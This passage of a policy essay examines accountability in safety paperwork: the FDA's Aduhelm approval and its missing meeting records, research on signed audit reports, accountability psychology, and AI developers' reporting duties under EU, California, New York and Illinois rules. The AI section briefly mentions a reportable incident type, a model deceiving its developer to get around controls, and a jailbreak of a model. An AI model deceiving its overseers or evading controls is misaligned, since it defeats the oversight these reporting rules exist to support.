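The statisticians saw a draft only two or three days before their comments were due, at least a month after their colleagues and Biogen started writing it. Dunn's office made some changes in response. The FDA's later internal review still found that the document gave the two sides unequal weight and leaned towards approval. The neurology director recalled meeting the statisticians' leaders to resolve the dispute shortly before the deadline, but the director of the statistics division did not recall any such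 meeting. Section 10.65 would not have required a note of such a meeting because it covers contacts with outsiders.

None of the committee's 11 members recommended approval.

### The statisticians' dissent

In March and April 2021 the two sides argued their cases before the FDA's Medical Policy and Program Review Council, a group of senior staff that advises on difficult decisions. The Office of Clinical Pharmacology supported the neurology reviewers. The minutes record the disagreement in enough detail for an outside statistician to judge it.

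| Question | Neurology and clinical pharmacology | Statistics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did Study 301 fail? | Fewer of its patients received a full course of the highest dose, and a few declined unusually fast | Once more patients could have the highest dose, it did no better than the low dose in Study 301, and did worse than the low dose in Study 302 |
| Could Study 302 be a fluke? | Extremely unlikely, given several favourable measures | The calculation counted measures chosen after the results were known |
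| Does removing plaque help patients? | Groups with more plaque removed declined less | In Study 302, individuals who lost more plaque did little or no better |
| What does an earlier, smaller trial add? | Its results resembled those of Study 302 | It was exploratory and did not correct for testing many outcomes |

Coin tosses illustrate the objection about flukes. Any particular sequence of ten tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so calculating that number after seeing the sequence does not show that the coin is biased. Including more tosses makes the number smaller but does not strengthen the evidence. The statisticians thought the simulations by Biogen and the pharmacologists had a milder version of this fault. The pharmacologists had a good reply on plaque, because a real relationship between groups can be hard to see in individual patients, whose results vary a lot.

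The council generally accepted that Study 302 was positive on its main measure, but gave unfavourable feedback on approval. Soon afterwards the FDA proposed accelerated approval instead, with the removal of plaque as the surrogate endpoint. Accelerated approval lets the agency approve a drug for a serious illness because of its effect on such an endpoint, which is a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

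On 26 April Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, held a meeting to decide. She supported accelerated approval, as did the heads of the agency's biologics and cancer centres and its directors of clinical pharmacology and medical policy. The director of the Office of Biostatistics dissented, saying there was not enough evidence for any kind of approval. The FDA approved Aduhelm on 7 June.

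The FDA began publishing the reviews on 22 June. Discoveries in Health Policy (2021), a blog, listed six published within about a week, including the full statistical review, a memorandum from Cavazzoni and a "concurrence memorandum" from Peter Stein, who directed the Office of New Drugs. Stein had to give his reasons in the memorandum, whereas a concurrence sheet would have needed only his signature.

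Cavazzoni had heard the objection, unlike the officials who approved the Challenger launch, and she overruled it in her own name. Recording the dissent did not stop the approval, but it let outsiders see what the agency's experts had disagreed about and who had made the decision.

The file was less informative about why the FDA had changed its mind on plaque. In November Dunn had told the outside experts that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", and the agency had written in its 2018 guidance that the evidence for doing so was not reliable enough. The FDA later cited results from two similar drugs, some of which had come out since the November meeting. New data were a good reason to change position, but also to go back to the outside experts, whom the FDA never asked about accelerated approval. BioCentury's *FDA's rationale for amyloid surrogate endpoint sure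 to spark controversy* (2021) concluded that the published reviews did not clearly explain the change.

### Who proposed the broad label?

The FDA first approved Aduhelm "for the treatment of Alzheimer's disease", which covers patients at every stage, although the trials had enrolled only people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. A month later, after criticism from doctors, the FDA revised the label at Biogen's request to say that treatment should start at those early stages.

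The agency said it chose the original wording because it had no reason to think the drug would bind to plaque only in early disease, and because it worried that patients whose illness progressed would fall outside a narrower label. But the House staff could not determine who at the FDA had recommended the broad label, or whether the agency's reviewers had agreed on it.

The earliest dated trace they describe is a Biogen presentation from March 2020, in which the company noted that the FDA had "signaled" that it would probably suggest a broad label. The FDA's minutes first show such advice on 17 June, more than three months later. Unless Biogen's staff had only inferred the agency's view, somebody at the FDA had told them by March. A one-line note of that conversation could have identified the person, but it might not have settled who first had the idea, because the person could have been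 passing on a decision from an internal meeting.

In May 2021 an FDA project manager emailed Biogen a revised draft of the label with the broad wording. Project managers usually coordinate a review rather than make its scientific judgements, so the sender probably passed the wording on rather than wrote it.

Leaders of Biogen's Alzheimer's programme worried that the company had no evidence on safety or benefit in patients with more advanced disease and could lose credibility. Biogen nevertheless had "NO plan to push back" on the broad label, according to an internal document. The House staff found no sign that Biogen told the FDA about these concerns. If it didn't, even complete notes of every call would not have recorded them.

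### The FDA's defence

FDA guidance encourages frequent contact between reviewers and companies, and there were good reasons for it here. Alzheimer's patients had few treatments, none of which acted on the underlying disease. Biogen held the data and knew how it had run the trials. If Study 302 had found a real effect, rejecting the drug because of a mistaken prediction of failure would have been a serious loss. The agency told the House staff that conversations like the one in Philadelphia are common because its scientists and the companies' scientists attend the same conferences.

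The FDA reviewed its own conduct after Public Citizen complained in letters of December 2020 and January 2021. Its reviewers finished on 30 May 2021, eight days before the approval. They found that the collaboration had "exceeded the norm in some respects", but saw "no evidence" that the contacts before Biogen's application were inappropriate. They were more critical of the joint briefing document, which they called "not an appropriate approach in this instance" because the FDA's own staff disagreed so much.

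The reviewers relied on the available documents and interviews with six people, and they reported that they could find no clear record of the number and nature of the informal contacts. Their finding of no evidence of impropriety is therefore only mildly reassuring. The missing records are also not evidence that anything improper happened on the unrecorded calls.

The House staff objected that the FDA had agreed to work with Biogen before it knew whether the data were promising. This criticism seems too strong, since the agency had to analyse the data to find out. Their complaint about unrecorded contacts is harder to answer, because the FDA's own reviewers suggested that a bulleted email summary might be enough for frequent meetings, and writing one would hardly have slowed the work.

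Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, defended the approval itself, calling the evidence "very, very solid" in Pink Sheet's *Woodcock Attributes Aduhelm Approval Controversy To 'Process Problems'*. She noted that the outside experts had not voted on accelerated approval, and suggested that hearing the FDA's internal disagreement might have influenced them. Both points are accurate, but the FDA had chosen not to ask the experts about accelerated approval, and experts weighing evidence should probably be influenced by a statistician's doubts about it.

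### What changed afterwards

In July 2021 Stein sent Cavazzoni a plan based on the internal review. He proposed regular training on how to document contacts with companies, and guidelines for joint briefing documents and for handling scientific disagreements. In August 2022 the FDA told the House staff that it was still carrying out the review's recommendations. When the committees released their findings that December, the FDA told ABC News that it had already started making changes consistent with them.

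Woodcock had also asked the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the watchdog for the FDA's parent department, to investigate (Oakes, 2021, *Woodcock calls for investigation into Aduhelm approval*). The Inspector General examined procedures and did not judge whether the approvals were scientifically sound.

The resulting study, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), covered 24 drugs and raised concerns about three, including Aduhelm. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, outside advisers or both. For one drug, some meetings with the company appeared to be missing from the file, and the FDA had not fully documented meetings about some of the others. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) noted that the Inspector General had found no malfeasance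 or systemic problems. Aduhelm was therefore unusual, but it was not the only drug with incomplete meeting records. Biogen had withdrawn Aduhelm in January 2024.

The HHS Inspector General recommended that the FDA define when its accelerated approval council must advise on a drug, and make sure that its files properly document meetings with companies. The FDA refused the first recommendation but agreed to the second. The Inspector General closed both on 18 May 2026, listing only the second as implemented.

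Section 10.65 had not changed by June 2026, so the regulation still leaves memoranda to the agency's judgement. Any improvement depends on staff following internal procedures, which the FDA already had in 2019. The Inspector General could check whether they do by asking a company for its own list of contacts and comparing it with the FDA's file, as House staff did for Aduhelm.

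## Does a named signature change behaviour? Studies from auditing, finance and psychology

Jack Gillum, Joe Kilminster and David Geisen each signed or sealed a document that turned out to be wrong or incomplete. Their cases cannot show whether signing makes people more careful, because investigators examined them only after something had gone wrong. If having to sign leads an engineer to recheck a calculation and correct a mistake, there is no failure to investigate.

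People who want safety documents to be signed usually hope that signers will check more carefully and report more truthfully. They may also want to know whom to question or blame if a document proves wrong. A signature can achieve either aim without the other. For example, it can help an investigator find the right person even if it changes nobody's behaviour.

To find out whether signing makes people more careful, researchers need many similar documents, some signed and some not, and a way to tell which are better. Company audits come closest to meeting these needs. Each year an outside accounting firm checks a company's accounts, and one of the firm's partners, the engagement partner, leads the work. Several countries have changed the law to require this partner to sign the audit report or disclose their name publicly.

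### Measuring an audit

Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they use substitutes, most often a measure based on accruals. A company that sells goods in December for payment in March counts the sale in December's profit. That part of the profit is an accrual, and it depends on judgement, for example about how many customers will never pay. Researchers predict how large a company's accruals should be and call the difference between the actual and predicted figures abnormal, or discretionary, accruals. A large difference suggests that managers may have adjusted the profit and that the auditor let them, but it doesn't prove an error.

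### Britain: partners sign in their own names

Britain required engagement partners to sign audit reports personally for financial years ending in or after April 2009. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared the first year under the rule with the year before. Abnormal accruals fell, and companies became less likely to hit an earnings threshold, a target that managers are often tempted to reach by adjusting the figures. Auditors issued qualified reports, in which they state a reservation about the accounts, more often. Reported earnings became more informative to investors.

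A change from one year to the next could have many causes, so the two researchers also looked at matched American companies and at companies elsewhere in Europe. The usual method for this is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in Britain) − (change in the comparison group)

For example, if abnormal accruals fell by 0.05 in Britain and by 0.01 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the rule would be −0.04. The actual estimate was −0.041. Researchers normally express accruals as a share of a company's assets, so a company with £100 million of assets would have about £4.1 million less in accruals that the model cannot explain.

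A fall of 0.041 in abnormal accruals is a surprisingly large effect for one signature. *Impact of Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes on Audit Quality* (Reid, Carcello and colleagues, 2015) studied British companies a few years later and put their average abnormal accruals at 0.068. The fall would be well over half of that average, though the comparison is rough because the samples and periods differ.

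Average audit fees hardly changed, rising about 0.2 percent from $475,900 to $477,000, according to the American audit regulator's review of the research in the Federal Register (2016). The increase was statistically significant after adjusting for differences between clients and auditors. If partners had been doing much more checking, they would probably have charged more, though they may have agreed some of the fees in advance or absorbed the extra hours.

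The regulator also pointed out that Britain had introduced several other audit and reporting rules at about the same time, during a financial crisis. Comparing British companies with foreign ones accounts for the crisis only if it affected both in much the same way. The comparison can't separate the effect of the signature from the effects of other reforms that applied only in Britain.

The Netherlands also introduced a signature rule. Allen Blay and three co-authors found no statistically significant change in the quality of companies' reported earnings there. They suggested that Dutch auditors may already have felt accountable enough, and done good enough work, for the rule to add little.

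### The United States: a name on a separate form

In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of American listed companies, proposed that partners sign their reports. It argued that "the act of signing itself" has important psychological effects. Large accounting firms replied that their partners already felt strongly accountable, and that a personal signature would expose them to more lawsuits and make audits more expensive.

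After six years of argument, the board settled on a compromise called Rule 3211. The partner still signs the report only in the firm's name. The firm names the partner on a separate document, Form AP, which it must file within 35 days after the report first appears in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The board dropped its plan to require a handwritten signature on the form, so someone at the firm types a name. The rule applied to audit reports issued from 31 January 2017.

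Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, studied the first year. Chan Li had also co-written the British study, so differences in the researchers' sympathies are unlikely to explain the different results. They had usable data for 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure, and used three comparison groups, each with a different weakness.

| Comparison group | Why it is useful | Its weakness | Audit quality on the main measures | Fees |
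| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large US companies whose shareholder meeting materials already named the partner | Same country and same months | Few companies published such materials | No significant effect | Up about 4 percent |
| US companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule | They just missed it | Different financial year-ends, so a somewhat different mix of industries | No significant effect | No significant effect |
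| British companies | Their partners had been signing since 2009 | Different laws and regulators | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Their regression for the first of these groups shows how the comparison works:

quality = α₀ + α₁·POST + α₂·UNIDENTIFIED + α₃·(POST × UNIDENTIFIED) + controls + company effects

POST equals 1 in the first year under the rule, and UNIDENTIFIED equals 1 if the public could not previously look up the partner's name. The coefficient α₁ measures changes that affected every company that year, such as a shift in the economy, and α₃ measures the extra change at companies whose partners had just lost their anonymity. If naming people makes them more careful, the effect should appear in α₃.

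The three main measures were discretionary accruals, a score that predicts misstated accounts, and the likelihood that the auditor gave a wrong opinion on a company's internal controls. The researchers added six more, and eight of the nine showed no significant effect. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their earnings more promptly. With nine independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is about a 37 percent chance of at least one false alarm. This result held against both American comparison groups, which makes chance a little less likely, but accountants dispute how well the measure works.

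The estimates were fairly precise, so a small sample probably doesn't explain the failure to find an effect. When the comparison group was companies that had already named their partners, the 95 percent confidence interval for the American rule's effect on discretionary accruals ran from −0.019 to 0.014. Even the most favourable end of that interval is less than half the effect that Carcello and Li reported for Britain.

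Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, came to a different conclusion about the same rule. They found that in its first year, audit quality and fees rose significantly and companies received their audit reports sooner. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an earlier version of that paper compared companies only with themselves in the previous year. When Cunningham's team did the same, they also found lower discretionary accruals and higher fees. But the improvement in accruals disappeared once they subtracted the change at companies the rule should not have affected, so the general trend explains it better than the rule does.

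Both teams studied the first year. Companies take more than two years on average to correct misstated accounts, so Cunningham's team had to use predicted misstatements instead of real ones. Partners might also behave differently once anyone can look up their record in several years of forms.

### Why the results differ

British partners signed the report, while American partners had their names typed on a form that few readers would open. Signing could explain the difference between the two countries if it makes partners more careful, but Dutch partners also had to sign, and nobody detected an improvement there.

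The accounting firms' explanation, that their partners were already careful, could explain the results in both the Netherlands and the United States. American partners face inspections, personal penalties and private lawsuits. In Britain, where the law did not allow class actions, a signature may have had more effect. But researchers can offer this explanation after any disappointing result unless they measured how accountable people felt beforehand.

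Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that discretionary accruals fell after the rule for clients with a high risk of litigation and for clients with weak internal controls. This fits badly with the idea that the threat of lawsuits had already made American partners as careful as they could be, because the rule should then have made the least difference where that threat was greatest. The researchers tested 11 characteristics of clients and auditors, though, and the pattern did not hold across their other measures, so it may be a coincidence.

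Deng, Kim and Ye offer a theoretical explanation for the mixed findings. When the public can see who led an audit, partners have careers to advance as well as reputations to protect, and in their model some cut their fees aggressively to get ahead. A rule meant to encourage care can then also encourage competition for clients, and the balance between these effects may vary between markets.

The simplest reading is that the British estimate is too high because it includes the effects of other reforms, and that a signature has little or no effect on audits. It is also possible that signatures have an effect only in places where people feel less accountable to begin with.

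### What names are good for afterwards

There is better evidence that names help people trace bad work. The PCAOB has found in its inspections that audit quality varies between partners at the same firm, and it uses partners' names to help choose which audits to inspect. In Sweden, where partners' names are public, Robert Knechel and two co-authors found that individual partners tended to repeat similar reporting failures. In Taiwan, another team found that when one of a partner's clients had recently corrected its accounts, that partner's other clients were more likely to have misstated theirs in the current year. The link was weaker for experienced partners.

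William Kinney, an accounting scholar, criticised the Swedish study because many of its results came from private companies and it did not account for how firms assign partners. If a firm gives its best partners the riskiest clients, a partner with many failures may still be a good auditor. The same caution would apply to an engineer who always gets the difficult reactors.

Even with that caveat, the result from Taiwan suggests that names can help regulators find errors, apart from any question of blame. If an analyst makes a mistake in one safety assessment, a regulator who knows her name can look for the same mistake in her other assessments. That requires a record that can be searched across companies and years. Form AP provides one for auditors, and the PCAOB lets the public search it by partner.

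Investors seem to have been slow to use this information. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024), early studies found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared. In an experiment by Tamara Lambert and two colleagues, however, people were less likely to invest in a company after learning that its audit partner had another client with corrected accounts. People may therefore use the information if someone shows it to them. Liu's *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017) found that the information available to professional analysts in Britain improved after the signature rule, partly because audits improved. Like the rest of the British evidence, that study cannot easily separate the effect of the signature from other changes in those years.

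### Chief executives and bank managers

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, American regulators ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear personally to the accuracy of their accounts by August 2002. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed that July, made certification a permanent requirement. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification is wilful. If fear of punishment makes people careful about what they sign, it should make these executives careful.

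Utpal Bhattacharya and two colleagues found no unusual movement in share prices when executives certified their accounts in 2002, or when they failed to. But Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found gains for bank holding companies whose executives had certified, perhaps because outsiders find banks especially hard to assess. Both studies examined what investors believed, not whether the executives had checked anything.

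Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys studied behaviour more directly and found that, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their profits less through accruals but more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target. The Act also created the PCAOB and introduced new rules on internal controls, so we can't attribute the fall in accrual manipulation to certification alone. The shift towards real decisions should worry anyone designing a sign-off, because it suggests that people under pressure may keep their promises about what the document covers and take shortcuts elsewhere.

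Since 2016, British banks have worked under the Senior Managers Regime, which resembles the armed forces' duty holder system. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, evaluated it in 2020, and most of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. The respondents were reporting on themselves to a regulator with power over them, and there was no comparison group. Their answers are reasonable evidence that managers talk about responsibility more than they used to, but do little to show that banks are run more safely.

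In July 2025 the government and the regulators consulted on making the regime simpler and less burdensome. Their proposals responded largely to complaints about cost and delay, but those who complained wanted to keep the principle of personal responsibility.

### When having to explain yourself helps

Psychologists have studied the broader question of whether people think better when they expect to justify a judgement to somebody else. In a typical experiment, everyone receives the same problem, but the experimenter tells only some participants that they will have to explain their answer. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and asked when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse.

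When people know their audience's views, they tend to move towards them, which takes less effort than thinking the problem through. When they don't, they are more likely to consider objections in advance, since any of them might come up.

People who learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it tend to examine the evidence more critically, while those who learn this after committing themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right. Accountability for how somebody reached a judgement generally works better than accountability for the outcome alone. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

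An ordinary sign-off fails most of these conditions. The author signs after reaching a conclusion. The first reader is usually a manager, and everyone knows whether they want the product to ship. The signer vouches for the conclusion and rarely has to explain the method. When Thiokol's managers reconsidered their advice on the night before the Challenger launch, they knew which answer their customer preferred.

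By the same reasoning, a company could improve a sign-off without changing the form. It could tell the analyst at the start of the project that an independent reviewer she has not met will question her about how she chose her tests. None of the auditing studies tested an arrangement like this, so its value for safety work is a prediction from laboratory results.

Such predictions can fail. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which people who worked at advertising agencies, including account managers, researchers and creative staff, took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the group they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. This fits the review's point about known audiences, and the participants were professionals doing something close to their real jobs. An engineer in Boeing's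 certification unit formally acts for the FAA but receives pay and promotion from Boeing, so a signature might make that engineer more attentive to either the FAA or Boeing.

Hall (2015) lists other harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more stereotyping by age. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock review the experiments that favour process accountability and point out blind spots in them. One danger is that a reviewer can correctly follow every step of a procedure that leaves out the hazard that matters.

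### Signing at the top of the form

For several years there seemed to be a much simpler way to make people honest. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people cheated less if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Signing first was supposed to remind people of their standards while they could still act on them. Two of the three experiments took place in a laboratory. In the third, a car insurer had apparently asked thousands of customers for their mileage, and those who signed first reported driving about 10 percent more, which could raise their premiums.

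In 2020 the same five researchers and two others, Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, reported that the effect had not held up. It did not appear in five related experiments, or in a close repeat of one of the laboratory studies with more than 1,200 participants. The researchers also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had very different mileages before anyone signed anything, which would have been extremely unlikely if the insurer had assigned the forms at random.

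In August 2021, Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, showed with the help of anonymous colleagues that somebody had almost certainly fabricated the insurance data. The recorded distances were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, whereas most real drivers cover middling distances and few cover very long ones. The blog did not establish who was responsible, and Ariely, who had dealt with the insurer, denied fabricating anything. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September.

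The failure of these experiments removes what had looked like strong evidence that a signature can change behaviour just by reminding people to be honest. It does not show that signing is useless, because the experiments mainly compared signing first with signing last. The psychological argument for signatures now depends more on whether the signer expects somebody to ask questions. In 2009 the PCAOB compared the effects of signing to those of executive certification, but the evidence on certification doesn't isolate the effect of a signature either.

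### Defensive paperwork

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, has argued that demands for accountability can make documents worse. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he described how checking can become a ritual that reassures people instead of informing them. He later argued that experts who fear blame start to manage the risk to themselves alongside the risk they were hired to assess. They add disclaimers, avoid firm opinions and keep records mainly to show that they followed the rules.

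Accounting firms predicted much the same about Rule 3211. PwC warned that named partners would be less willing to make professional judgements, and other firms expected higher costs. In a mathematical model by Joseph Carcello and Rudy Santore, partners whose names become public similarly gather more evidence and report more conservatively than would be best overall. In one American comparison, fees rose by about 4 percent with no clear improvement in quality, which is consistent with defensive work. But the other two comparisons showed no significant fee increase, so the evidence for defensive work is thin.

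In the British results, auditors issued more qualified reports once they had to sign. They may have become more willing to tell investors about real problems, or they may have added reservations to protect themselves. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the additional companies that received qualified reports later ran into trouble more often than similar companies that did not.

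Safety documents have the same ambiguity. An analyst who fears blame may write down that she tested the valves only at room temperature, which the regulator needs to know. But she may also add 40 other caveats, most of them trivial, and an official who reads all 41 may miss the one about temperature. Defensive writing can therefore hide a limit about as well as omitting it would, while better protecting the writer from blame.

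When false reassurance can kill people, a signature that makes authors a little too conservative may still be worthwhile. A regulator can also give authors less reason to write defensively by asking narrower questions. A statement of one specific check, which FirstEnergy's green sheet lacked, leaves far less room for disclaimers than a general promise of accuracy. The regulator could also ask the author to rank the limits of a finding and explain which of them could reverse its conclusion. An author who ranked the temperature limit fortieth would then have made a specific claim that a reviewer could dispute.

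There is some evidence that requiring fuller reports improves audits. Britain later required them from auditors and company audit committees, and Reid and colleagues found that abnormal accruals then fell by 0.019, or about 28 percent of their average. Other changes could again have contributed. Two of the team, Carcello and Li, had also written the British signature study. Elizabeth Gutierrez and colleagues studied the same reform and found no clear improvement in audit quality. Requiring fuller reports is therefore a promising addition to requiring signatures, and the evidence for each is about equally strong.

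### From accounts to technical safety

Auditors and safety reviewers both examine evidence that a company produced, depend on its cooperation, and reach a judgement that outsiders cannot easily repeat. The company also pays for the audit, as Biogen and Boeing paid for most of the analysis in their cases.

An auditor works for a separate firm and has many clients, whereas the author of a safety finding is usually an employee who answers to one employer. If accountability makes people try to satisfy the audience that matters most to them, an employee's signature may be less useful to the regulator than an auditor's is to investors.

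Errors also take longer to surface in safety work than in auditing. A misstated account that comes to light usually does so within a few years, when the audit partner may still be at the same firm. The corrosion at Davis-Besse went unnoticed for several years, and the dangerous combination of ducts and fuel on the Nimrod existed for much longer. People who expect to have moved on by the time a fault is found, or who think an accident very unlikely, have less reason to fear being asked about a document they signed.

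Signatures might achieve more in safety than they did in auditing. American audit partners already had inspectors checking their files and could be sued for mistakes. Many people who write safety findings face neither inspections nor lawsuits, and no outsider knows their names. If the accounting firms were right that a signature adds little where accountability is already strong, it should add more where accountability is weak. The studies of auditors cannot show whether this is true, because they all covered a heavily regulated profession.

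A regulator could test whether signing changes how reviewers work without waiting for accidents. It could give experienced reviewers safety reports with planted errors, and randomly assign some to sign a general approval, others to sign a statement of exactly what they checked, and the rest to return their comments anonymously. If anonymous reviewers caught a planted error half the time and a signature raised that to 60 percent, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 390 reviews in each group, which is a lot for one company but manageable for an industry. The experimenters would also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by objecting to everything.

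## What AI developers must put in writing, and who signs it

Few outsiders know who writes the safety findings on a new AI model, so a signature might make a difference. Of the four main laws and codes that cover frontier developers, from the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, only the Illinois law requires anyone to sign a safety document. An outside auditor must sign it, and the audits do not start until 2028.

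The United States has no general federal reporting duty. In a September 2026 guide to existing law, the Singaporean news outlet CNA wrote that a company may have no clear obligation to publicly disclose alarming behaviour it discovers while testing a model, unless there is also a data breach, harm to consumers, an effect on investors or an industry-specific rule.

### Europe: a written case for each model

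The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how developers can meet those duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show another way that it complies. The Commission was due to start enforcing these duties in August 2026.

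A signatory must write a Model Report before it puts a model on the market, and must normally give the EU's AI Office access to the report by the time of release. In the report, the company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, which makes the document close to a safety case. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

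The AI Office also receives the results of the relevant evaluations, an account of how the company ran and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 50, five random samples have only about a 10 percent chance of including such a run. The company must add any run that materially affects how one understands a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples.

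Each updated report needs a version number, a date and a changelog of what changed and why. These let an official see that a conclusion has changed since the last version, though not who changed it. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its justification, it must finish the update before releasing the change. The Aircraft Evaluation Group had no such protection when Boeing extended MCAS.

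Names are largely absent. The Code does require signatories to assign responsibility for risk at every level of the company, and gives an arrangement that would satisfy it:

- A board committee oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research or products own the risks those activities create.
- An executive who does not run them, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the work.
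- Someone like the head of internal audit assures the board that the system is adequate.

The company describes this allocation in its safety framework, a separate document that the AI Office also receives. Officials can see there which post is responsible for a risk, but nobody in those posts has to state that they read the Model Report. Giving monitoring and product work to different people is still a safeguard, one that Robert Lund of Thiokol lacked when he had to act as both engineer and manager on the same evening.

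The Code treats dissent as a matter of company culture. It lists allowing staff to challenge decisions about risk as an example of a healthy culture, and signatories promise not to retaliate against people who take concerns to the authorities. In the Model Report, the company must explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision, but it need not mention any objections from its own engineers.

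### California: summaries, and a ban on false statements

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy). Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

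When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally.

The law is weak here because it requires only a quarterly summary, not the original assessment. Somebody who had no part in the assessment may write the summary, and an official reading it could be unable to see what the summariser left out, as NASA's managers were with the Columbia slides. The law also doesn't require the company to name who wrote the assessment or who approved the summary.

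SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this exemption among the bill's amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The enacted maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes more than $500 million a year.

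American nuclear law holds a company responsible even for an honest mistake. Under SB 53, the state may have to argue about good faith, and it is unclear whose good faith counts. Suppose an analyst knows that a safeguard fails in one language, her manager has forgotten, and a communications officer publishes an unqualified claim that it works. Without a review trail, neither the company nor the state could easily prove whether the claim was reasonable. Developers therefore have an interest of their own in recording who checked each claim.

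One objection to the ban, raised in the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, was that the risk of liability gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. It is less of a worry for the published summaries, because the law requires large developers to include them. A company could still make the summaries as bland as possible, but the good-faith exemption reduces the need to do so.

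### New York and Illinois: faster notice

New York's law is similar to California's but gives developers less time to report incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version of the law on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois then became the third state with such a law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and added independent audits. The texts give these deadlines for reporting a serious incident:

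| Where | Time allowed | Recipient | After the first report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Developer may amend |
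| New York | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Developer may amend |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Developer may amend |

The three states also require notice within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on what someone at the company knows and when. California counts from the discovery of the incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. These could be a week apart if an engineer sees the logs on Monday and a lawyer decides the following Monday that the incident is reportable. Illinois uses only the second starting point, which is harder for a company to delay.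 None of the three states requires the company to report who first noticed the incident, so an official would have trouble checking the date.

A short deadline also means the first report will often be wrong. All three states say a developer "may" correct it after learning more, so a developer that honestly reported a minor incident and later found it was a major one would have no clear duty under the incident rules to amend its report. The 2020 aviation law, by contrast, requires important corrections.

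The states also define an incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or other harm that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. California's legislators narrowed some of these categories to actual harm when they amended the bill. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 injured nobody, so it would probably not have counted. A discovered weakness is often the last warning before an accident, though legislators may have wanted to spare officials a flood of trivial reports.

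New York requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement naming three contacts who will answer questions from officials. This gives officials someone to call, which a corporate signature does not. Even a contact who knows nothing about the analysis can find the person who did it, if the company has kept track of who that was.

### Where a telephone call might be enough

Model Reports and documents that a developer must publish on its website have to be in writing, but it is less clear whether incident reports do. Each state requires its officials to set up a mechanism for reporting the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Officials could satisfy this with an online form, which would preserve the company's own words, or with a hotline, which would leave only what the official wrote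 down unless the state recorded the call.

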